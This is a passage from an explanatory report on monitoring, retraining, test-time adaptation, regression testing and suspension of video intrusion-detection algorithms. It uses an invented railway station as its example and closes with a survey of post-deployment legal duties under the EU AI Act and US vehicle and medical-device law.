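The choice also depends on how operators cope with false alarms. In the impact assessment, operators who faced 277 alerts a day dismissed a fifth of the correct ones, which left 5.6 intrusions a day without a response. If the threshold were raised on all cameras and operators again confirmed 98% of correct alerts, 5.3 intrusions a day would go without a response. Slightly more people would then get help, even though the algorithm would detect fewer people.

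Keeping the old threshold and paying for more staff may be better still. Each rainy day, this would add 6.2 hours of work, costing about €250 at an invented €40 an hour, and avoid three misses, which the station valued at €500 each. It works only if the extra operators stay alert when nearly all the alerts are false. The station would also have to revise its limit of 72 openly and redo the impact assessment.

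Switching the algorithm off in rain removes the false alarms but also all 18 detections. A rain gauge is a better basis than an operator's impression for deciding when it is raining hard enough to switch it off. Staff also need to know that the system is no longer detecting intruders.

A second sensor can reduce either false alarms or missed intruders, depending on how the station combines the alerts. In the earlier comparison of the algorithm with a light beam, both detected the same 152 of 200 intruders, and at least one detected 188. If the station requires both to agree, most false alarms will disappear, but recall will be 76%. If it accepts an alert from either, recall will be 94%, but staff will have to answer the beam's false alarms too. Recall would be 98% in that case if the two sensors' errors were unrelated, but both have trouble detecting people who crawl.

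### Retraining on local footage

Retraining makes sense when the picture is good and the model still misses people. The retraining itself can be quick, as it was for Paul and colleagues, but collecting and labelling suitable footage usually takes much longer.

When the station retrains the model, it should add footage of staged events and any misses that drivers or the light beam have revealed to the alerts that operators have already checked. Training on the checked alerts alone may reduce false alarms, but they include no examples of the people the old model missed.

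Retraining can also make a model worse in conditions that the new footage doesn't cover. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared two ways of retraining image classifiers on ten datasets. On images like the new training data, retraining the whole network gave accuracy about 2 percentage points higher than retraining only the last layer, but on images unlike that data it was about 7 points lower. Retraining the last layer first and then the whole network did better than either method. Retraining on a month of winter footage could therefore improve a station's detector in winter but make it less accurate in summer.

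Unlabelled footage is much cheaper, but methods that add it to training had limited success in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2022), which tested them on datasets that included the wildlife cameras described earlier.

### Models that adapt themselves

Some methods adjust a model while it is in use, without any labels. Many networks rescale their internal signals as they process an image:

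$$\hat{x} = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Here $x$ is a signal, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are its mean and spread in the training data, and training sets $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Fog can shift these signals out of their usual range. A method called BN-Adapt replaces $\mu$ and $\sigma$ with values from the latest batch of images, which may bring the signals back. Another method, TENT, also changes $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to make the model's predictions more certain. It does this by lowering their entropy:

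$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the probability the model gives to class $c$.

In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) tested both methods, and a third that skips uncertain images, on small photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage at five severities. On average, adaptation raised accuracy by 12 to 13 percentage points. At the highest severity, TENT raised it from 56% to 81%. But each method did worse than the original model in 6 or 7 of the 75 conditions. Most of these had mild damage, such as light fog or a slight change in brightness, and the original model was already right at least 90% of the time. If a camera's images are good on most days, leaving adaptation always on could lower accuracy on those days, even though it would help a lot on bad ones.

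The benchmark is also unusually favourable to adaptation because its ten classes are equally common. At the invented station, only about one in 648 batches of 200 windows contains an intrusion. Entropy is lowest when a model gives the same answer every time with complete certainty, and at the station that answer would be "no intrusion". The model would then never raise an alert, but its accuracy would stay above 99.99%.

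Researchers call this kind of failure "collapse". *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) found that it can happen when models adapt to several shifts at once, very small batches or an uneven mix of classes, all of which are normal for video cameras. The study traced collapse to some noisy images that cause large changes in the model, and filtered them out.

Another approach uses two copies of the model, a "student" that learns from the predictions of a "teacher", and the teacher slowly follows the student's changes. The slow pace is meant to keep errors from building up. In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), however, accuracy on very long sequences of images still fell below that of the original model. Teachers that changed faster did better at first but worse later. Keeping the teacher fixed prevented this drop, and the student still became more accurate than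 its teacher.

Guha Majumdar and Saha saw no collapse over 256 batches, but their sequence may have been too short. At 200 images a batch, the size in their main test, the station's cameras would produce that many windows in about 28 minutes. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) used much longer sequences, and all but one of the leading methods it tested eventually did worse than a model that never adapted. Resetting an adapting model to its original state at regular intervals worked at least as well as those methods.

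These studies tested image classifiers, so they don't show how often a detector on a fixed camera would collapse. They are still a good reason not to let an intrusion detector adapt without supervision. An operator who wants to try adaptation should run the original model alongside the adapted one, test both every day on recordings of staged intrusions, and reset the adapted model as soon as it does worse than the original.

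### Why every update needs the old tests

A retrained model can lose abilities that nobody meant to change. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* that machine learning systems, unlike ordinary equipment, have to repeat earlier stages of testing, partly because their behaviour changes with their training data. Training twice on the same data can also produce two different models, because the starting weights and the order of the images are usually random.

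An update can raise average accuracy and still introduce new errors. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) studied "negative flips", images that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. Operators may mind these more than the old errors, because they have learned where the old model tended to fail and put their patrols there.

Suppose the station's supplier offers an update, and the engineers run both versions on the 200 recordings.

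| Invented recordings | Total | Old version detects | New version detects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upright | 160 | 152 | 160 |
| Crawling | 40 | 28 | 24 |
| All | 200 | 180 (90%) | 184 (92%) |

The new version has higher overall recall, but it misses 16 of the 40 people who crawl, compared with 12 before. A difference of four could be due to chance, so the station should stage more crawling intrusions before it installs the update.

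A US Air Force test squadron similarly checks that upgrades don't break a system's initial capabilities, one of its members said at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions* (2023). Another speaker recommended small, frequent tests in many settings over one large test at the end. Small tests suit updates well, as long as someone combines the results.

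Changes to thresholds, camera software and compression need the same treatment, since each can alter the output even when the model stays the same. The supplier should not be able to install an update remotely before the operator has tested it. The operator also needs a copy of the old version, so staff can restore it within minutes if the new one fails in service.

### Suspension and return to service

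Stopping a failed system can be less safe than keeping it running. If recall at the invented station falls to 80%, the algorithm misses four of the 20 people a day it should detect. Without the algorithm or extra patrols, staff might miss all 20. The station would do better to keep the algorithm running, tell staff that it has become less reliable, and add patrols. But if a weapon detector starts to raise false alarms that send armed police after students, suspending it protects people straight away. The organisation running the system should write separate suspension rules for misses and for false alarms, and decide in advance who can stop the system at night or at the weekend.

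For the station, the rules might be as follows.

- If a camera fails its health check, staff stop relying on that camera at once and send a guard.
- If recall falls below 85%, patrols begin the same day and continue until the system passes a new test.
- If false alarms exceed 72 a day and staff can't answer them within the time limit, the operator suspends the cameras that cause most of them.
- If two attempts at repair fail, the managers compare the system with alternatives such as a fence, and consider withdrawing it.

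Engineers need evidence that a repair worked before they return the system to service. They first test the system under the conditions that caused the failure. If the problem was rain on uncovered cameras, a test on a dry day can't show whether the repair worked. They then repeat the older tests, because a repair can cause new faults.

If the station stages too few intrusions, an algorithm that works may fail the check by chance and stay out of service. With 200 staged intrusions, the station needs 180 detections to be 95% confident that recall is above 85%. An algorithm with a true recall of 90% would reach that mark only slightly more than half the time. With 400 intrusions, the pass mark is 354, and the same algorithm would pass about 86% of the time. Staging 400 intrusions is expensive, but the station can spread them over several weeks while the algorithm runs and patrols continue. Managers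 should remove the patrols only after a pass, starting with the cameras that have the best results.

### Legal duties after deployment

The EU's AI Act will require the providers and users ("deployers") of high-risk systems to do much of this. *Article 72*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires the provider to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 20* requires the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that doesn't conform to the Act. The Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it if they have reason to think that it presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions.

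Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health. The provider must investigate, but must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*). A fall in recall from 90% to 60% that hurts nobody would not normally require an incident report.

| Law | What requires a report | Deadline | Status in October 2026 |
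| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident with a likely link to the system | 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Not yet in effect for high-risk systems |
| US vehicle safety law | The maker determines that a vehicle has a safety defect | 5 working days | In force |
| US medical device reporting | A device may have caused a death or serious injury, or a malfunction could do so if repeated | Usually 30 days | In force |

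Sources give different dates for the start of the European reporting duty. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026, while *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives 2 December 2027 for the Act's listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The later dates matter in practice because the 2026 amendment postponed the rules that define a high-risk system. It did not change the start date of Articles 72 and 73, but they have no systems to apply to until those rules take effect. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced guidance on incident reports, which was still a draft on the Latvian bank's page.

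The exemption for systems already on the market could discourage suppliers from making major repairs, because a significant design change would make a system subject to all the duties. The European Union's amendment leaves unclear whether retraining on local footage counts as such a change. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

Police use is also harder to monitor. The deployer's duty to monitor and report does not cover sensitive operational data held by police, and the European Commission's *Recital 155* excludes the same data from the provider's monitoring. A face recognition provider might therefore never learn about the false matches it most needs to study.

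In the United States, a car maker that finds a safety defect must tell NHTSA and the owners and fix the defect for free. The repair can be a software update, and NHTSA doesn't have to approve it first. A completed recall is evidence that the maker has installed a remedy, but it doesn't show that the remedy works. In December 2023, for example, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add controls and warnings meant to keep drivers attentive while using Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system. In April 2024, after more crashes in cars with the update, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether it was adequate.

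The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles updates to medical software more systematically. A maker can submit a "predetermined change control plan" when it applies to sell a product. In the plan, the maker lists the intended changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without a new application. For example, the maker of an X-ray program could plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and promise that recall on images from existing scanners will not fall below a fixed limit. The FDA published its final guidance on plans for AI software in December 2024. The plans are voluntary, and significant changes outside them generally need a new application.

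No comparable duty covers most of the cameras in the earlier sections. The invented station's detector would probably fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules even after 2027, because it identifies nobody and the Act's list of critical infrastructure includes road traffic but not railways. In the United States, no general federal law requires a city police force, school, shop or local transit operator to re-test a video algorithm or report its errors, though some cities and states have their own rules. Buyers in that position have to put the duties in the contract. It should require the supplier to give notice of every update, let the buyer refuse an update and restore the old version, provide access to scores and logs, and pay for repeat tests when the system fails.
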